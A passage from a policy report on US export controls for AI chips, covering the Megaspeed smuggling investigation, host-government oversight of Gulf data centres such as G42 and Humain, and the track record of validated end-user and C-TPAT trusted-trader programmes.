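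Lutnick may have had little to do with the November rule, since BIS attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites Politico's view that the wording suggested he had been bypassed. It also cites Axios reports that the Commerce Department had delayed action on remote access for a year and that Lutnick resisted limits because he feared trade tensions with China. Concern about trade tensions is a reason for light rules, but it doesn't show how well vendors vet their customers.

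### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most important test so far of whether Nvidia's own checks work. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. It began in 2015 as 7Road International (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, 2026). Senator Cotton's office (2025) wrote to Lutnick on 13 October 2025 that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. If so, its origins alone were reason to ask who controlled it.

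Inquisitr relays Wall Street Journal reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for top chips destined for Chinese companies. It also cites Politico on accusations that Megaspeed used subsidiaries to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors into China. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Senator Warren said at the December hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai, although Huang had claimed to have counted every one.

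Much less is established. The dates below come mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, as reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
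| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean officials check Megaspeed's site and interview its chief executive |
| 16 November 2026 | The departments disclose the investigation, now a criminal one under the Justice Department |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. On 24 November the prime minister said the investigation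 of Megaspeed would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and describes its business as "legitimate and lawful". On 12 November it announced that an American law firm would count all its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls. A full count could show whether chips are missing, but Megaspeed is paying for it, and a count alone would not reveal who had been renting the chips.

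Nvidia says it followed the law and did not sell restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. In a prepared statement for House investigators on 1 December, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang admitted in the same interview that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang repeated this in public two days later, telling senators "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but he did not say that Megaspeed was responsible.

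How well Nvidia vetted Megaspeed is still unknown. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority, lists what Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done and why it had stopped selling. Huang could have been expected to know more about a customer worth billions of dollars, especially with 27 days to prepare, though the head of a large company need not know every customer's file and Nvidia's staff may have kept good records on Megaspeed.

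There was also a possible conflict of interest. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, notes that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Huang says he never gave her confidential information, and it is not established that the relationship affected any sale. A government department would normally remove an official with such a tie from the case. A company that relies on its own checks needs a similar rule, and someone with the power to apply it to the chief executive.

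### Weak enforcement or weak private checks?

Nvidia's defenders can argue that the government, not the company, failed in this case. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS blacklisted it. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino 2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson, who said the company stopped even though Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and BIS had sent no "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. If officials suspected Megaspeed from 2024, they could have sent Nvidia such a letter before it shipped more chips.

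The administration's critics say much the same. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. A single case is also a poor measure of private vetting. The public seldom hears when Nvidia turns away a suspicious buyer, so the known cases will look worse than the full record.

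But the timing also supports the case for official vetting. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records. Nvidia may have reached its own conclusions by then, but the request alone would have alarmed most companies. If Nvidia acted because of the request, it was responding quickly to the government, which is useful but doesn't replace official vetting.

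The block also had less effect than a place on the Entity List would have had. Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia and those it could bind by contract, whereas the Entity List is public and applies to every supplier of goods subject to US export rules. On 24 November 2026 Nvidia's directory still named Megaspeed as an official cloud partner, according to Faisal, so a reseller or lender that consulted it would have thought that Nvidia trusted the company.

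Some of the missing evidence may soon appear. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has ordered Lutnick to preserve the department's records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Nvidia's files would be at least as useful. If they show that staff raised doubts about Megaspeed before May 2025 and managers overruled them, better warnings from BIS would not have been enough. If the staff looked hard and found nothing, the government probably held information that no vendor could have obtained.

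## The case for government oversight of data centres abroad

American agents checked Megaspeed's site in June 2025 with Singaporean officials. The Singaporean authorities have the power to enter a building in Singapore or seize the servers inside, but US officials and Nvidia have no such power of their own. This is the main argument for making governments answer for the data centres on their territory.

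A host government's laws also bind every operator in the country, including one that bought its chips second-hand and has never dealt with BIS. The government's customs officers can stop servers at the port. If a shell company ships its chips to China and dissolves, Washington can still hold the government responsible. If it does, the whole country could lose its supply of chips because of one operator's misconduct, so the government has a reason to watch all of them.

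### Checks by US officials

In an end-use check, officials confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS can carry out a check before it grants a licence or after delivery. At a data centre, an officer might compare the serial numbers in the racks with the export papers and ask who uses the machines. BIS stations some officers abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates.

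The officer can enter only if the company and the host government agree, and generally sees only what the company chooses to show. A licence or approval letter can also require the company to provide, for example, access to customer contracts and usage records. Without such a condition, the officer could count Indosat's 32 racks without learning about INF Tech.

If BIS cannot complete a check for reasons outside its control, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions to supply the company, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence. If the company obstructs the check or lies, BIS can put it on the Entity List. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS also acts when a host government prevents the check. It begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List after 60 days and to the Entity List after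 another 60. A government can therefore only delay the Entity List process, but four months is long enough for a company to remove all the equipment from a data centre.

### Promises from the host government

A government can instead promise the United States that its operators will keep the chips secure and away from forbidden users. The Data Center VEU required such an assurance, but governments can also negotiate one for a whole country or a single large project.

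The agreement determines whether local officials, Americans or both together inspect the data centres. It can also require the host government to hand over records that local privacy law would otherwise protect, which no operator could lawfully promise by itself.

A breach is a matter between the two governments. The United States cannot fine the UAE, but it can stop approving exports or put the country in a less favourable group under the EAR. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with such measures in its November 2026 rule. These penalties hurt honest operators as well as guilty ones, and the United States may hesitate to impose them on a country whose help it needs elsewhere.

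### Supervision by a local regulator

A promise is more useful if someone in the host country is responsible for making sure it is kept. The host government could put a regulator in charge of overseeing large data centres and have it report to the US government, much as bank supervisors in different countries share information about the same bank. Its inspectors could enter without notice under local law and demand tenant lists, contracts and records of how much computing power each tenant used. If they found a forbidden customer, they could order the operator to disconnect it that day, and courts could impose fines or confiscate chips.

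Continuous supervision would also help with a problem that Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, calls drift. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then some cooling, then another building. Each change looks minor, but the site eventually becomes something US officials never assessed. A local regulator could follow the growth from building permits and power connections.

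The regulator would have to be independent of the operators, though, which is difficult where the state owns them. Chavez describes no such regulator in the Gulf, where the United States has relied on agreements, licence conditions and American companies.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, in return for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 had worked with Huawei and other Chinese companies, which worried US officials. As part of the deal, Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

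Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, although both governments helped shape it. The companies have not published it, but Chavez pieces together its main terms from press reports and Microsoft's statements. G42 agreed to obey US export controls and to adopt customer checks that exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee of the two companies is meant to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of relying on Emirati courts.

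In September 2024 the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE, with restrictions on who could use them. Microsoft runs its Azure cloud there inside a G42 data centre. The agreement appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates, so G42 could run other chips in the next hall that the agreement would not cover.

G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez describes these as voluntary steps that went beyond the agreement, but G42 took them partly in anticipation of it. They are the best evidence from the Gulf that government-backed pressure can change an operator's behaviour. A vendor alone could have asked for the same steps, but G42 had more reason to comply when its access to American technology depended on both Microsoft and the US government.

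### The 2025 agreements and the chips that followed

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership. Its centrepiece is a campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which G42 is to build and American companies are to help run. The UAE made broad commitments to protect American technology, but the two governments had not settled the detailed security conditions when Chavez was writing in October.

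Saudi Arabia's projects centre on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by the crown prince. In one project, Amazon is to operate the cloud, but in another, Humain is to own and run the Nvidia chips itself, which leaves the United States with much less influence over who uses them.

| Date | Decision or plan | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary US–UAE agreement | Reportedly up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42 and the rest for American companies |
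| May 2025 | Nvidia's plan with Humain | 18,000 GB300 chips at first, and several hundred thousand over five years |
| November 2025 | US approval for G42 and Humain | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| July 2026 | US rule for the UAE | No published limit for approved companies |

The GB300 is a recent version of Blackwell. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the approvals to 19 November 2025. By then, Saudi Arabia also had an AI agreement with the United States.

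The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not say what they were. It added that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about them, so officials may not have finished writing the conditions when they announced the approvals. Chavez had expected licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and staff, require auditable logs, and give the United States a right to inspect. It is not known whether the final conditions included all of this. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clearer plan for exports to the Gulf.

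There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the layout of a server room. But hiding whether US officials may inspect a site, how often the operator reports or which customers it must refuse does little for security. As long as these terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the duties G42 accepted are stricter or much looser than those BIS wrote into the Data Center VEU programme. Chavez found no sign that BIS had approved any operator under that programme by October 2025, perhaps because the agency preferred tailored agreements for large projects.

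### The UAE's approved companies

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case licensing for the main companies in the UAE with a list of companies that can receive advanced chips without a licence (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). BIS also moved the country from Group D:4 to A:5, which is mostly close allies. This would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept it for everyone not on the list.

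The list consists of all UAE government agencies (including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations), G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The eight companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They would gain little in the UAE from the trusted status in the AI OVERWATCH Act, but an American neocloud not on the list could gain a lot.

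The UAE rule combines government oversight with trusted status, because operators received standing approval under an agreement the two governments had already made.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no stated role, although either could have blocked an approval under the Data Center VEU. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a former Commerce official who said the new arrangement left no room for debate within the administration. Earlier licences for G42 had caused such debate, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers.

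BIS published no security standard, customer list or reporting schedule for the approved companies. The conditions attached to G42's earlier approval may still apply to the chips it received under that approval, but it is unclear whether they cover new chips received without a licence. Approved companies are still subject to the restrictions on users and uses in part 744 of the EAR.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it or they "become U.S. companies" by then. After that date they would have to apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. If it means only incorporating in the United States, the same Emirati owners could stay in control. If BIS wants American shareholders or managers, it is asking the UAE to give up much of its leading AI company. The deadline suggests that US officials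 did not want to rely on the Emirati government's assurances indefinitely.

The November rule has made the legal position less certain. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for exporting the most powerful chips to the UAE rested on wording from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS rescinded most of that rule on 19 November. BIS probably did not intend to free the rest of the UAE from licensing, but exporters should check the amended § 742.6 before they ship.

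### Saudi Arabia in late 2026

Saudi Arabia has no such list and is not in Group A:5, but Humain continues to expand. In August 2026, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AMD chips were running in the kingdom and serving Humain's customers there "and beyond". In October, Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

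In September Humain released an Arabic language model built on MiniMax-M3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to a report in China's state-run Global Times, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), Humain trained it further on more than a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of Arabic text. Using a downloaded Chinese model does not give a Chinese company access to American chips, so this is not evidence of a breach. But if Humain's licence bans Chinese technology, as Chavez expected, somebody had to decide whether a model counts as Chinese technology. Because the licence conditions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Humain needed permission or asked for it.

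### The draft rule of March 2026

For a few weeks in early 2026, the Commerce Department considered asking many more governments for commitments. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that officials had drafted a rule requiring companies to get US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, with more requirements for larger purchases.

| Size of purchase, in GB300s or equivalent | Reported requirements |
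|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Simplified review, with some exemptions |
| Between 1,000 and 200,000 | Approval in advance, a licence and some openness about operations |
| About 200,000 or more, owned by one company in one country | Involvement of the host government, with security commitments or investment in the United States |

The middle row comes from 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, which notes that it was unclear how much operators would have to disclose. Reports differ on the condition for the top tier. Freifeld (2026), citing a document seen by Reuters, wrote that officials were considering investment in American data centres *or* security guarantees. In Bloomberg's account, as relayed by TrendForce, allied governments would provide strict security commitments *and* "matching" investments, at a ratio the draft did not specify. Under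 the first version, a rich government could have invested instead of promising to guard the chips.

It makes sense to ask more of larger buyers, since they can do more harm and can handle the paperwork more easily. But the top tier would not have covered most of the cases that worry officials. The 2,304 chips in Jakarta and the roughly 36,000 in Aolani's order both fall in the middle tier, where the host government had no reported role. Four companies with 150,000 chips each could also have put 600,000 in one country without any of them reaching the top tier. G42 would have reached it in two years at the reported rate of 100,000 chips a year.

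The investment condition is unrelated to what happens inside a foreign data centre. It might be a fair requirement for access to scarce chips, but a government that meets it has not shown that its operators can be trusted.

The department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. Freifeld quotes a US official as saying it "was always a draft and remains a draft". According to Morgan Lewis, the head of BIS told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned a single replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. The firm expects the UAE rule to be the template for other countries in the Gulf and elsewhere.

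### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, launched the American AI Exports Program under an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The programme is meant to sell American AI abroad. A Fudan University analysis treats it and the withdrawn rule as separate initiatives, and they do have different purposes.

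Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and security services for foreign customers. The government supports the packages it selects with loans and diplomacy, and may also process their export licences faster. Selection does not give an operator trusted status, because the operator still has to follow the export rules.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, complained that the order did not make clear which operators could benefit. A package might involve selling chips to a foreign owner, or an American company might keep the chips and sell cloud services from them. IFP wanted the government to favour the second arrangement in countries that are not close allies, because an American operator can identify its customers and cut them off. It also asked the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for customer checks, cybersecurity and smuggling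 prevention in any package that gives a foreign country direct access to many chips.

Without such standards, the programme could work against careful vetting. Officials whose job is to promote exports would press for quick licences while BIS tried to find out who would use the chips.

### Sovereignty and customers' secrets

Governments may not want American inspectors in data centres that hold their citizens' medical records or their own tax files. European governments have already pushed back against dependence on American cloud companies. In France and Germany, Microsoft and Google work with local partners on "sovereign" clouds that operate under local law. When the March draft became public, Capacity's *Washington* (2026), a telecoms trade press article, warned that the draft could redefine digital sovereignty.

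Supporters can reply that oversight by a local regulator respects sovereignty more than any other form. The inspectors answer to their own parliament or ruler, and the US government receives reports rather than access to the data centres. Countries are free to refuse this oversight, but the United States has no duty to sell them chips. A government that has asked for 100,000 chips will accept this argument more readily than one that wants a few hundred for a university.

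Customers also worry that inspectors will see their data or trade secrets. For most purposes inspectors don't need to, because they can apply the threshold in § 744.24 if they know who owns each customer, how many chips it rents and when. Operators can also use confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. However, this makes it harder to confirm what customers are doing, for instance whether a Chinese tenant that claims the exemption for recommender systems is really training a language model.

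### Bargaining in place of security tests

The more serious objection is that governments may trade chips for things unrelated to security. In the July rule, BIS justified the UAE's better treatment by citing its export controls, but also its help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth over $1 trillion. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the change as a reward for the UAE's wartime help, which doesn't show how well G42 checks its customers.

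Private interests may also have played a part. Senator Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX, a state-backed investment firm, had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a reposted CNBC article, reports that MGX also used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. In the same rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. None of this proves that money influenced the decision, but the promise is hard to defend as a security test because officials have not yet seen the applications.

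Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the criticism as "inaccurate" and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Supporters can also argue that government oversight is powerful because governments can bargain. G42 gave up profitable Chinese ties because so much else depended on good relations with Washington, and a BIS questionnaire would not have achieved that.

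This is a fair point about what bargaining can achieve, but it would be more convincing if the public could see what the United States got for the chips. Publishing the conditions would let Congress and rival operators check whether two companies with the same safeguards received the same treatment, though it would not remove politics from the decision.

A host government also has its own reasons for wanting its data centres full. The UAE effectively controls G42, and Saudi Arabia owns Humain. A Saudi regulator that wanted to disconnect one of Humain's biggest customers would have to confront a company chaired by the crown prince. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the kingdom as deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships. The kingdom has every right to do so, but it may not share the US government's view of which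 customers are dangerous.

Defenders would answer that these governments want more chips every year and would not risk losing access to them for one Chinese tenant. That is probably true while they depend on American supply, but less likely if the United States comes to depend on their money and military help. The safest response is to keep US officials' right to inspect the data centres, so that they do not have to take the regulator's word.

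### Compared with trusted status

Under trusted status, the operator is liable. BIS can withdraw its approval, fine it or blacklist it without harming its competitors. Government assurances spread responsibility more widely, and the penalties are less targeted. If G42 rented chips to a forbidden customer, punishing the UAE would also hurt Microsoft and Oracle, which have projects there, and would strain a military partnership. Emirati officials know this, so the threat is weaker than it looks on paper. A combination works better, in which the operator loses its status for its own misconduct and the government is liable only if it helped or refused to investigate.

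Agreements between governments are also slow to make. According to IFP, the United States spent a year on intensive high-level talks with the UAE before the May 2025 announcement. The rule on approved companies took another 14 months. BIS could not repeat this with dozens of countries at once, whereas it can vet an operator anywhere once it has a standard application. After a breach, though, a local regulator could be on site within hours, while BIS might wait weeks for permission to visit.

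A local regulator could help most in overseeing remote access. A government's general promise provides little information about individual tenants, and only operators that apply for trusted status provide customer lists. A host government could demand these lists from every data centre in the country and compare them with company registers and payment records that BIS cannot normally see.

Small rentals illustrate the need for government oversight. G42's November 2025 approval covered up to 35,000 GB300s. Even if those were only as fast as H100s, the limit on unlicensed rentals in § 744.24 would be about 2% of their total computing power. G42 has said it excludes Chinese companies. If it started renting to one but stayed below the limit, the US government might find out only if an unpublished condition required G42 to report the customer or the Emirati government chose to share the information.

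## Whether approval in advance has kept out bad conduct

Approving an operator in advance makes sense only if officials can predict its behaviour from its record and promises. Data centres offer almost no evidence on this. BIS may never have approved one under the Data Center VEU programme, and it published its list for the UAE only in July 2026. But in other fields the US government has been approving companies and then relaxing its controls on them for more than twenty years.

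### The first validated end-users in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (June 2007) created validated end-user status, which let suppliers ship certain controlled goods to an approved company in China without a licence for each order. BIS wanted to make trade with known civilian customers easier and give its staff more time to scrutinise unfamiliar ones. The same rule also tightened controls on 31 categories of goods that could help China's military.

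BIS named the first five companies that October. Two were Chinese contract chipmakers, SMIC and Hua Hong NEC. The others were Applied Materials China, which services chipmaking equipment; the American chip company National Semiconductor; and an aircraft-parts joint venture of Boeing, Hexcel and the Chinese state company AVIC I. According to BIS's *New BIS Program Changes Export Rules on Targeted Products For Select Companies* (2007), the five had received about 18% of licensed US exports to China in 2006. They had accounted for 150 licences in five years, or about six a year each, so officials already knew a good deal about them.

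*Export Controls* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the vetting worked. Commerce staff checked each applicant's ownership and compliance record, searched their own enforcement files, asked whether the goods suited the company's business and consulted the intelligence agencies. A committee of several departments then had to approve the company unanimously. The committee did not visit any of the first five companies before approving them, because its members knew them from their licences.

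After approval, Commerce reviewed each company every six months. Once a company began receiving goods under the programme, the review also covered export records. The committee could then order a visit if something looked wrong, and every company had agreed in its application to accept one.

### Inspectors without permission to visit

The companies could not keep that promise by themselves. In October 2007, the month of the first approvals, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control inquiries without its permission. It also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two governments agreed on terms for visits.

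Commerce fell back on a 2004 understanding about checks on licensed goods. This meant the approved companies had to obtain a statement from the Chinese government for their shipments, which the programme itself did not require. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers preferred to keep using licences. Commerce requested one visit, then agreed to postpone it. Its export control officer in Beijing did not know how a visit was supposed to work because nobody had written the procedures.

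Few exporters used the programme. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved to receive chipmaking equipment had received any through it, and about 94% of such exports to China still went under licences. GAO recommended suspending the programme until the two governments had agreed on inspection visits and Commerce had written procedures for them. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding was enough, but it reached a new agreement with China in January 2009, and officials told GAO that visits had begun. The agreement is classified, so the public does not know what inspectors may see.

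GAO measured how well Commerce was prepared to check the companies, not whether they diverted anything, and it could not show that licensing worked better. Between 2002 and 2007 Commerce approved 1,466 licences to export chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required a check after delivery. GAO says that such checks "remain limited", but Commerce did not let it publish the number of checks.

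### Ties to military companies

Critics outside the government thought the vetting itself had failed. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *In China We Trust?* (2008) argued that two of the five companies were too close to China's arms industry to qualify. China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes military electronics, controlled Hua Hong NEC through a chain of companies. The State Department had punished another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries in December 2006 under a law against arms proliferation to Iran and Syria. AVIC I, which part-owned the aircraft-parts venture, built fighters and bombers, and its export arm was under American sanctions.

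The report also explained that an approved company could cheat by ordering more than it needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. Exporters reported their shipments only once a year. If officials discovered the diversion, the company might lose only its approved status.

This criticism is based on ties and risks, not on evidence that either company had diverted goods. Commerce checked ownership as part of its review, so it probably knew of the ties and gave them less weight than the critics did. Both positions are defensible, because a parent company can pressure a subsidiary, but a civilian factory that depends on American equipment has a strong reason to resist.

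SMIC's later history is the closest thing to a test of the 2007 approvals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it from the programme in December 2016. The bureau's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) says that SMIC had asked to leave and that BIS was not responding to "activities of concern". Four years later the U.S. Department of Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List, citing evidence of its dealings with China's military industry. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020) quotes an official as saying the department had "hard evidence" that SMIC's clients were using their chips to support the Chinese military. Another official called the restrictions preemptive.

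The dates when SMIC took on those clients are not public. The committee may have been right about SMIC in 2007 and the company changed afterwards, or the committee may have missed something. American policy towards China had also hardened, so officials may have judged the same business more severely.

The complaint in 2020 was about SMIC's customers. The Chinese military could benefit from a machine that never left SMIC's factories, just as a company in Shanghai can use a server rack that stays in Jakarta. A programme that checks only where the equipment is would miss both kinds of use.

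Applied Materials China was another of the first five. In February 2026 BIS announced that its American parent, Applied Materials, would pay a penalty of about $252 million. According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), the case concerned 56 unlawful shipments of equipment to SMIC, worth about $126 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) names the parent and its Korean subsidiary, but not the Chinese subsidiary that BIS had approved in 2007. The case therefore doesn't show that the approval was a mistake, though it does show that a good record in one part of a group is weak evidence about the rest.

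### Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC

BIS later used the same status for a different purpose. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, where South Korean and Taiwanese companies had large factories. It did not want to shut these factories down, so in 2023 it expanded the programme to let a few foreign chipmakers bring in most American equipment, software and technology without licences.

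The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), announced on 29 August, ended the validated end-user status of the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix from 31 December, along with that of a plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost its status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

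The status ended because policy changed, and the rule contains no allegation of misconduct by the companies. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the arrangement a "loophole" and complained that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. BIS also said that it intended to grant the companies licences to keep their existing factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them. It probably would not have planned to grant any licences if it suspected the companies of diverting equipment.

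BIS expected the change to add 1,000 licence applications a year. But at the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that the US government had given Samsung and SK hynix annual approvals to bring chipmaking tools into China during 2026. TSMC said soon afterwards that it had an annual licence for Nanjing. These annual approvals fall between a licence for each order and a status with no end date.

Other approved companies will have noticed that BIS withdrew the status without alleging any misconduct. The threat of losing trusted status is a weaker deterrent if an operator expects to lose it anyway. In the earlier example, an operator that stood to gain $50 million by cheating, and to lose a $100 million fine and $400 million in future profit, would comply if the chance of detection were above 10%. If it thinks there is an even chance that a change of policy will cost it the $400 million regardless,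 cheating puts only $200 million of that at risk:

50 ÷ (100 + 200) = 17%

Inspectors would then have to catch one cheat in six instead of one in ten to deter it.

### How much a clean record proves

| Removed | Companies | Reason that BIS gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SMIC | The company's own request |
| 2024 | CSMC, Huahong Grace and AMEC | None, though AMEC had also asked to leave |
| 2025 | Samsung, SK hynix and the Dalian plant | Closing a "loophole" |

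Huahong Grace is the successor to Hua Hong NEC, one of the two companies the Wisconsin Project had criticised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) removed Huahong Grace from the programme and added 140 other companies and organisations to the Entity List. BIS did not add Huahong Grace, CSMC or AMEC to that list, so it may have had only general doubts about them.

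None of these removals came with a public finding that a company had diverted goods it received under the programme. That is evidence in favour of vetting, but its strength depends on how likely officials were to notice any diversion.

Suppose that two of ten approved companies are secretly diverting goods, and that each has a 10% chance of being caught in any year. (These figures are invented.) The chance that officials catch neither of them in five years is:

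0.9¹⁰ = 35%

Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that all ten were honest or that two were cheating should therefore be only 74% sure, after five clean years, that all ten were honest. If the chance of detecting each cheat were 40% a year, both would escape detection for five years less than 1% of the time, so the same clean record would be nearly conclusive evidence that all ten were honest.

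Officials made no visits in the programme's first year and have not published how many they made later. Intelligence agencies may have watched more closely than the public can tell, but on the public evidence the Chinese programme looks more like the first case than the second.

The committee started with customers that already had good licensing records, and those customers might have behaved just as well without the status. This isn't a problem if the programme is only meant to save time on safe customers, but it matters more if BIS wants to approve operators that have no record.

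### Trusted traders at the border

US Customs and Border Protection has tried advance approval on a much larger scale. After the attacks of September 2001, it set up the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), which promises importers, carriers and other companies fewer inspections if they protect their supply chains against terrorists and smugglers. Thousands of companies have joined. A company describes its security in writing, customs officials check its record, and officers later make a visit, called a validation, to see whether the description is accurate.

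In *Cargo Security* (2005), GAO found that customs gave members lighter inspections once it had accepted their paperwork, although officers had validated only about a tenth of them. Officers and the company agreed in advance on what each validation visit would examine, so the visits were not full audits. A 2006 law required customs to validate new members within a year where practicable, and to revalidate them at least every four years.

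More visits did not make the records of them reliable. GAO reported in *Supply Chain Security* (2008) that the officers' electronic checklist filled in "no" by default, so a reader could not tell whether a company lacked a safeguard or the officer had skipped the question. In 2017, GAO found that a new computer system had altered some members' dates, which made it harder to track which visits were due. The programme's data were also too unreliable to show whether members had fewer inspections.

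All these findings concern the quality of the checking, not how many members smuggled anything. A count of seizures would not show that either, because customs opens fewer of the members' containers and so has fewer chances to catch them. Members would look more honest than other importers even if they were not. A fair comparison requires random inspections at the same rate for members and non-members. BIS would have the same problem if it visited approved data centres less often than others and then cited how few violations it had found there.

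### The approved chip designers

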